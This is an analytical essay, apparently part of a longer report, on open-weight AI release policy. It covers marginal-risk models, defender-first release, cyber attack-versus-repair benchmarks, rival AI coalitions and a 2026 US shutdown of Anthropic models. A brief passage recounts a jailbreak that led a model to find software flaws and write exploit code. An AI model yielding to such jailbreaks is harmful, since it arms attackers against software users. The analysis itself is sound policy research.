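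"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six questions for estimating marginal risk: who would misuse the model and how, how much of this harm already happens, what defences exist, what risk the open model adds, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer depends on. The paper checks seven published studies of misuse and finds that six didn't fully cover these questions.

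In their own two examples, they judged the marginal risk low for finding security holes in software, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because someone could adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop without the filters a hosted service would apply, and the victim had no good defence.

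The judgement about security holes was about the models of early 2024, and it rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption is hard to maintain now that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

Estimates of marginal risk also depend on what a model is compared with. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft's safety framework takes into account what a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Moonshot applied a similar test when it tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from extending what freely available models could do. Under such a test, each release makes the next one easier to justify. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 10%, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the total risk would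 be 2.6 times its starting level.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect. It adds that a company can easily misjudge how capable a competitor's model is or how weak its safeguards are. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a company's carelessness can still do harm when a competitor is already careless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline includes existing AI.

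Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had already rejected a related excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what they would like the whole field to do. They also point out that a publication makes the most difference to people skilled enough to use it but who couldn't have produced it themselves.

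Defenders gain from publication only if a remedy exists. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Doctors may have no vaccine for a new virus, so publishing instructions for making the virus would mostly help attackers.

### Who would find a substitute first?

Commey built a mathematical model of this problem with three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its AI. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders work in many separate organisations, from volunteer software projects to hospitals. The developer has already built an AI useful for both attack and defence, and chooses one of four policies: controlled access, release to defenders first with the weights published later, open weights with safeguards, or open weights with few restrictions.

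Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute at a yearly rate λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries (λS) and 0.70 for defenders (λD).

Publishing the weights would give every group the AI at once, but it would add capability only for groups that would otherwise have nothing comparable. Release therefore adds q·exp(−λt) to a group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the AI is to that group and exp(−λt) is the probability that the group would otherwise still have nothing comparable. The table assumes that q is the same for every group.

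| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having none after a year | Capability that release adds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% | Nearly q |

On these numbers, releasing a model helps defenders more than it helps spies, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether to release it then depends on how many such attackers there are and how much harm each can do.

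If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, release helps the adversaries more. Commey gives a case where the substitution rate is 0.2 for adversaries (λS) and 1.5 for defenders (λD). After a year, release adds 0.82q to adversaries and 0.22q to defenders. A coalition hopes to create roughly this situation by letting members buy good hosted models while holding adversaries back with chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the coalition succeeded, it would have a stronger case for keeping weights private.

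Release can also favour adversaries if the AI is better suited to attack than to defence. At Commey's starting rates, release would favour adversaries after one year if the AI were at least 29% more useful to them than to defenders.

Commey also considers an adversary that already has a good substitute for the AI. Withholding the AI then doesn't reduce that adversary's power, and the developer has to weigh the benefit of release to defenders against extra misuse by others and any permanent harm. The Chinese government probably already has good substitutes for many of the things that American models could do six months ago.

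### Can defenders use a head start in time?

A defender-first release, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview, gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders do this at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, their chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ))

If there is no deadline, the fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute. The part in brackets reduces this chance to account for the public release. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders take just under five months on average.

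| Case | Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average wait | Success with a three-month window | Success with a one-year window | Success with no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's starting values | 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Faster rival | 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Commey's slow defenders | 24 months | 3 months | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The faster rival is an illustration that doesn't come from Commey's paper. Its λS of 2.18 corresponds to the middle of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in cyber ability. The 0.53 is only a rough guide, because the time between two releases isn't the time an adversary needs to get a working tool.

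Extending the window beyond a year barely improves defenders' chance of success in any of these cases, but faster patching helps much more. If defenders facing the faster rival patched twice as quickly, their chance with a one-year window would rise from 0.53 to about 0.70.

### Attackers have less work to do

Giving both sides the same AI may still leave defenders behind. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker has to find a flaw and write an attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The paper models each step before shipping as one attempt a week with some chance of success.

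If both sides have Mythos Preview, their rates imply that an attacker is ready after about seven weeks on average, while a defender ships a patch after about ten. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender usually ships first. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch.

Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having better AI than attackers, and gain little when both sides improve together. They compared public release, defender-first release and withholding the model from both sides, using four pairs of successive AI models. Defender-first release was best in 80% to 95% of the runs, depending on the pair. For Mythos Preview, the best period of defender-only access was about 168 days.

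This result is more favourable to withholding than Commey's, largely because Landolt and colleagues assume attackers can't get the new AI, or an equivalent, before its public release. The faster rival in the table would have a 63% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. The weekly success rates are also weak evidence, since they come from five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

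Direct tests give mixed results. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI systems both attack and repair tasks in five software environments. The solutions weren't public, so the systems couldn't have learned them in training. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. The researchers also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws:

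| AI model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. Opus 4.7 succeeded at 39% more attacks than repairs, which is above the 29% threshold where release starts to favour adversaries in Commey's model. However, a success rate is only a crude measure of usefulness.

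Some repairs also fail later. Heldt and colleagues found that in 92 of 524 checks, another attack worked after the defender had stopped the original one. The checks overlap, and the researchers chose software they knew well, so these results may not hold for software in general.

Evidence from real attacks is somewhat more encouraging for defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese companies that couldn't get it. Relative to the Chinese companies, the American organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

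But both before and after the launch, the 13 organisations disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell because the organisations disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Early access therefore seems to have helped defenders without giving attackers new openings, but it hasn't yet measurably reduced attacks. Mosk couldn't observe whether users installed the patches, and exploited flaws are too rare to rule out a moderate rise or fall in their number.

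The programme also affected software it didn't cover. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the 13 organisations' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' products. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend, but the shift could still benefit a hospital whose records system comes from a company that never had access to Mythos.

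Excluding Chinese companies may harm other countries. Mosk notes that attackers exploit flaws in Chinese-made routers and cameras to build large networks of infected devices. People outside China also own this equipment, and its makers can't use Mythos to find the flaws.

### Each policy wins somewhere

Commey ranks the four policies by the benefits of access, including privacy, competition and local control, minus the harm from attacks and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. At the starting values, defender-first release scores slightly higher than open weights with safeguards. Its best window is 1.72 years, but Commey considered only windows of up to two years and warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

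To find out how much the ranking depends on the starting values, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over a chosen range for each. Commey then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Wins with the main ranges | Wins with the wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
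| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages depend on how wide Commey's ranges are. Controlled access won 32.3% of the combinations with the wider ranges but only 7.7% with the narrower ones. The percentages would be the chances that each policy is right only if every combination within the ranges were equally likely to describe the real world, and nobody has evidence for that.

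Controlled access wins most often when opportunistic misuse is severe. With the main ranges, it wins in 38.2% of the input combinations where misuse is in the top quarter of its range, and in 2.5% where misuse is in the bottom quarter. Its share of wins also falls from 25.3% when adversaries find substitutes slowly to 12.9% when they find them quickly.

The assumed benefits of openness have a larger effect. As they rise from the bottom quarter of their range to the top quarter, controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. So two people who agree about attackers could still choose different policies, because one puts more value on a health service being able to run AI on its own computers.

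Commey starts by assuming that removable safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make the AI 13% less useful to defenders. If the safeguards deterred few people but often blocked legitimate security work, open weights with few restrictions could be the better choice.

### Where Commey's model is weakest

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but one event can give both a substitute. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, spies and hospitals could download the same file on the same day. Hospitals might need longer to get the hardware to run it, but adversaries were no longer the only ones with a way to get a model that capable. The assumption fits theft and distillation better, since hospitals don't steal or distill models.

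Commey acknowledges that the starting values are invented. Nobody has measured how long spies or hospitals take to find an adequate substitute, or how much harm amateurs would do with a newly published model. Even the idea that adversaries are faster than defenders is an assumption. Developers could collect some of the missing evidence by recording when each partner in a defender-first release got access and when its patches reached users.

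Commey's model also leaves out the race between developers. It starts after one developer has finished its AI, so it can't show whether publishing the weights would help a rival build the next one. Preventing that is one of the main reasons a coalition would keep the weights private. Commey discusses commercial motives separately. A company that sells hosted access may withhold more than is good for the public, and a company that profits from wide adoption may publish too readily, because other people are harmed by misuse.

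Anyone using Commey's calculation has to supply their own estimate of the harm from a catastrophe. Commey's starting value for the permanent harm from releasing weights with safeguards is 0.38, only slightly more than the 0.34 assigned to one year of benefits. Even the wider ranges stop at 0.90, less than three years of benefits. Someone who thinks a published model could help start a pandemic would enter a far larger number. Commey shows that if the number is large enough, controlled access is better than open release however quickly adversaries find substitutes. None of the 2,048 combinations covers a disaster on that scale, so their results are more relevant to hacking than to biological weapons.

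## What coalitions exist, and who belongs to them?

Withholding chips or models from China works only if the countries that supply them cooperate. The United States has formed a group of governments called Pax Silica to work on AI supply chains, and China has founded a rival organisation with different aims. Like Amodei, the members of Pax Silica are interested in chips, but the group asks far less of them than he would.

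| Initiative | Led by | Began | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | United States | December 2025 | 7 at first, 24 in June 2026, 25 by August, 27 by late 2026 |
| AI Opportunity statement | United States | June 2026 | 35 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China | July 2026 | 29 at first, 38 a month later |
| San Francisco Declaration | United States | November 2026 | 10 at first |

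ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, lists the seven governments that signed the first Pax Silica declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and several others followed. Ten more joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories at that point. Italy, Paraguay and Portugal have signed since, bringing the total to 26 countries and the EU.

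Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement but isn't a full signatory. Canada is an observer.

### What the members have promised

The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* want to cooperate on every layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models. They hope to rely less on a few suppliers, respond together to unfair trade, and help one another enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. They don't name an adversary. Their only commitment on sharing is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, so a member could refuse to sell chips to another without breaking any rule.

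No one could enforce a rule either, because the declaration isn't legally binding. The European Commission confirmed this when the EU joined, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

The AI Opportunity statement, which 35 countries signed at the June summit, is looser still. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories favour "pro-growth" regulation, more cross-border investment and wider access to compute. They may also export their AI technology jointly. They support "both open and closed-source models", so a company in a member country could publish a frontier model's weights without contradicting the statement. The American-led group has therefore not adopted a requirement to keep frontier weights closed, the part of the coalition strategy that conflicts most with broad access.

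Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. Yet that week the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic still barred citizens of every partner country from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A State Department representative told The National (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*) that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". The two goals may be compatible, but membership in Pax Silica did not prevent a hospital in a partner country from losing access to its model.

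A smaller group went further on November 15, when the United States and nine other members (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK) signed the San Francisco Declaration. They plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. They also want a joint list of technologies that need more protection, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Helberg's reason for the list was that one country may design a chip, another build the machine that makes it and a third own the port that ships it.

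A joint list could become the basis for common export controls, which Amodei wants. But neither the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, nor Taiwan was among the first ten signatories, and they hold the two most important bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands was due to sign the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, but Taiwan wasn't on that list either.

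### Very little money so far

In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no public record of how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be less than twice the $152 million that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia are paying for Ai2's open-model infrastructure.

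The most developed project is Pax Pass, a system to verify cargo and speed trusted shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it and closed applications on 20 August. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean suggests that tracking cargo in real time could help governments enforce export controls. It might, but the smuggling that shows up in trade data went through Malaysia, which hasn't signed the Pax Silica declaration. Bean says a later phase could include countries outside the group, such as Indonesia.

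Private investors may eventually matter more than the fund. Bean lists SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE as proposed investors, but says Pax Silica has produced few tangible results so far and needs firm deals.

### How it compares with Amodei's coalition

The table compares Amodei's six goals for a coalition of democracies with the commitments in the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity statement, and with the reported contents of the San Francisco Declaration.

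| Amodei's goal | What Pax Silica's members have agreed |
|---|---|
| Share chips freely and deny them to adversaries | Try to give trusted partners access; cooperate on enforcing each country's own controls; draw up a joint list of technologies to protect |
| Adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks | No such rules; a preference for pro-growth regulation |
| Spread AI's benefits, for example through joint drug approvals | Promote investment and trade; nothing on medicines |
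| Defend one another | Treat the security of supply chains as a shared responsibility; no promise of mutual defence |
| Reject AI-powered repression | No limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons |
| Support one another through job crises | No support scheme; cooperation against dumping and overcapacity instead |

The two overlap on little besides the supply chain. This matters for the argument that a lead gives more time for safety, because a government can join Pax Silica without testing any models. Their terms of entry also differ, since Pax Silica has no published standard on repression for applicants to meet.

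### A coalition of democracies or a supply-chain club?

Most of the 26 countries are democracies, but hereditary rulers govern Qatar and the UAE, and Kazakhstan's government is authoritarian. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the AI Opportunity statement mentions democracy or human rights, although the statement's signatories list the rule of law among their shared values. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some observers in India have described Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could control bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Carnegie adds that the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than chips.

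American officials don't claim that shared democracy holds the group together. The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reported that, at the launch, the State Department called it "a positive-sum partnership" among countries that want to stay competitive, and said the aim was not to isolate others. Bean defends the mixed membership by arguing that no country can supply all the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs, so the United States should draw on whatever each partner does best.

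There is a good case for a supply-chain club. A strict democracy test would have excluded Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, and the UAE, which has money to invest. Washington would then have had to look elsewhere for minerals and capital.

That defence is much weaker if the aim is to keep powerful AI out of the hands of repressive governments. Bean also describes Pax Silica as a way to prevent authoritarian dominance of AI by China and Russia. A club that includes autocracies can work towards that goal, but it can't assure people in those autocracies that their own governments won't use AI against them.

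Joining has also been controversial in some democracies. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) argued that international cooperation would help Europe achieve "tech sovereignty". But Tao, writing in China's state-run Global Times and citing Euronews, reported that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". France hasn't signed in its own name.

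In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested in November against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). Other governments still want to join, including Lithuania, whose foreign minister announced plans to sign in September, as reported in *Budrys* (Daily Baltic, 2026).

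### China offers membership without conditions

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Nine more had joined by mid-August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which relayed a South China Morning Post report.

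Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's annual AI conference for the first time to promote the organisation. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that he warned of "new historical injustices" if countries had unequal access to AI, and promised to support open-source models. In a position paper released on 23 July, China called on countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and right to choose their own paths.

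That language appeals to governments for different reasons. Poor countries may take it to mean that they won't have to depend on American companies, and repressive ones that nobody will ask how they use AI on their own people. European officials also talk about digital sovereignty, but ChinaTechNews points out that they mostly mean control over their infrastructure and data, not freedom from criticism by other governments.

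China has made few specific commitments. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), another Global Times article, reports that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, or 1,000 a year. ChinaTechNews notes that nobody has independently confirmed the 5,000 figure.

China also has far less hardware to share than the United States. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that says China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and the United States about 75%. Models are easier for China to give away, because a foreign user's download doesn't use up Chinese chips.

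### Two ideas of what an AI organisation is for

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares China's proposal with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they published their scores and data so others could check them.

AI coalitions differ in purpose. Some bring together countries that already share values and write rules for them, accepting fewer members in return for closer agreement. Others try to attract as many countries as possible by offering access to technology and help with development, and accept that members may agree on little else.

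To measure the difference, the researchers scored each body 0, 0.5 or 1 on how strongly it emphasises each of five principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. A body that stressed only rights and safety would score −2. They also gave each body up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

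| Body | Who can join | Orientation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | African states | +1.5 | 2 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | −1.0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that share its values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

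Among the 15, only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative from 2023 were open to any state and strongly emphasized sovereignty and development. WAICO's position could change as it starts work, because the researchers scored it on its stated intentions, while they scored several of the others on finished legal texts. Its machinery score is already out of date, because it now has a founding agreement, a list of members and a secretariat in Shanghai, which would earn it about three points.

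Guey and colleagues left out Pax Silica, which doesn't fit either theory well. It is a club, but it doesn't require members to share political values, and its declaration contains almost nothing on rights or safety. On the same scale it would probably score near zero, close to the UN and far from the older Western groups. The United States has given up some of the political unity of a values-based group without gaining the broad membership that China is aiming for.

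Governments seem to want what China is promising. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies they studied made development its central aim.

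### Nobody has to join to download a Chinese model

Alibaba's Qwen models show how far Chinese technology can spread without a treaty. People downloaded them more than three billion times in six months, according to Hugging Face figures reported by ChinaTechNews. The same report put 2026 downloads at 418 million for Google's Gemma models and 227 million for Meta's Llama. Developers have also made more than 300,000 modified versions of Qwen.

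Those download figures suggest that Qwen is much more popular than its American open-weight rivals, but they don't show how many people use it, because one company can download the same file thousands of times while another downloads it once and serves a million customers. The figures also leave out people who use closed American models through hosted access, so Qwen's lead in downloads doesn't mean it leads in AI use as a whole.

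Users may also get Chinese political censorship with a model. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI, an American government body, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. It studied only one Chinese developer, so the result can't be applied directly to Qwen or Kimi. Someone who holds the weights can try to train such answers away, as others do with refusals. But an education ministry adapting a model for schools would first have to notice which answers were slanted.

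China's supply of open models also depends on companies that are free to stop publishing them, even though Xi has promised to support open models. Lim and Wen note that the contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones didn't necessarily result from geopolitical planning. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, private and sold hosted access to it. Anthropic suspects that other Chinese laboratories are starting to hold back their best work. Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an exception so far.

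### Washington considers making countries choose

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity statement. American officials wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. They didn't name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the letter was meant to show that countries couldn't have it both ways.

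Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then China's organisation, and was the only country known to have joined both, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*. China has already restricted mineral exports to put pressure on the United States, so Washington wants other suppliers. Kazakhstan's minerals make it useful to Washington, but its close ties to both sides make it less dependable than Washington would like.

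The State Department still hadn't sent the undated draft by 19 August, and wouldn't comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Kazakhstan hasn't publicly chosen a side and was still on Pax Silica's list of signatories in late 2026. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Kazakhstan and 16 other Pax Silica members didn't, so Kazakhstan's absence isn't good evidence that Washington had shut it out.

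Chinese commentators used the draft to present their own side as the open one. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Qi and Yin that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market. After the San Francisco meeting, another state-run newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

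The US government has trouble getting even American companies such as Apple to avoid Chinese suppliers, and a government in Central Asia has less reason than Apple to put American policy first. Qi and Yin relay a Wall Street Journal report that Apple has been testing Chinese memory chips because AI data centres have caused a shortage. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, doesn't want Apple to buy them.

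The threat of exclusion is also weak while members get so little. Pax Silica doesn't guarantee anyone chips or access to frontier models, and Bureaucracy Times couldn't confirm that its fund had paid out any money. Bean warns that the whole approach will fail if partners don't see clear benefits. A country would also lose little by leaving WAICO, since its hospitals and companies could still download Qwen. Washington could give countries a stronger reason to choose a side by offering faster approval for advanced chips only to those that stayed out of China's organisation. That would be much closer to the bargain Amodei has in mind, but it could push countries that refused it towards Huawei.

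## What does dependence on another country's AI cost?

The US government can threaten to exclude its partners partly because so many of them use American AI. In June 2026, it showed that it could quickly cut off access to that AI, even for allies and without warning.

### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of security partners. On 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to the models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

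Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak behind it, which made Fable point out several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, the order denied allies an ability they could still get from a Chinese company. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it says CAISI's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

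On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained unavailable. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he called this group "certain trusted partners".

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It had also made four broader promises:

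- The government gets early access to test powerful new models and their safeguards.
- Anthropic quickly tells the government about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It works with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

All four are promises to the American government. None of them gives a hospital in Lyon or Osaka any notice before another shutdown.

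### Was it about the jailbreak?

A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so it doesn't explain why the order singled out foreigners. The department may have used export controls, which cover transfers to foreign countries and nationals, because they were the quickest legal power it had.

Some observers cited in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the administration was using the June order to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.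 He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own publicity. He argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon will eventually persuade a government to treat it as one. Semafor had also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That concern would explain the focus on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, at least for Mythos.

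If the US government's quarrel was only with Anthropic, a country could protect itself by also buying from OpenAI. But on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a short list of government-approved partners. It reportedly did so at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The cases differ, because OpenAI held back a new model while Anthropic had to withdraw one that people already used. Still, they suggest that a second American supplier offers little protection against the American government.

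### What the allies lost

The foreign organisations that already had Mythos lost a tool they could have used to find flaws before attackers did. The American organisations on Lutnick's list got it back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could regain access.

The European Union mainly lost an offer of access, rather than a tool it was already using. Chatham House notes that Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order stopped the offer within days. European banks had never had Mythos, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

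The ban also applied to foreign safety testers. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, but three days after the release, the institute's British staff could no longer legally use it. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

Foreign buyers now have to plan for another shutdown, even though this one lasted only nineteen days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop held during the shutdown, found that the main reaction abroad was alarm about an American "kill switch", with much less concern about what the model could do. The order, which was meant to reduce a security risk, therefore gave other countries stronger reasons to stop relying on American AI.

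### "Trusted partners" at Évian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were switched off. At the opening dinner, several delegates discussed an exemption from the ban with American officials, mainly Lutnick. It would let a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences.

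French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment, as Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron expected progress within weeks. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said both sides would gain if Europe used the best models.

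Washington didn't commit itself in public. A White House official said the administration was talking to its allies and remained committed to dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* interprets the American position as an extension of US chip policy, under which Washington decides who gets the technology, for what purpose and on what terms. A trusted-partner scheme would fit that policy well. It would restore access for some allies but also let Washington rank them.

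On the last day, the leaders had lunch with 11 technology executives, but the shutdown hardly came up. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told Politico that nobody addressed it "head-on", though he had raised the importance of countries depending on one another's supply chains (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but that the lunch produced nothing binding.

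The summit adopted nine joint statements on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none on access to AI models. In their statement on the economy, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing AI's risks and opportunities, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. Macron (2026) also announced in his *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* that "a number of democracies" would build a platform over the following months for setting common standards on frontier models, and that ministers would finish the work in September.

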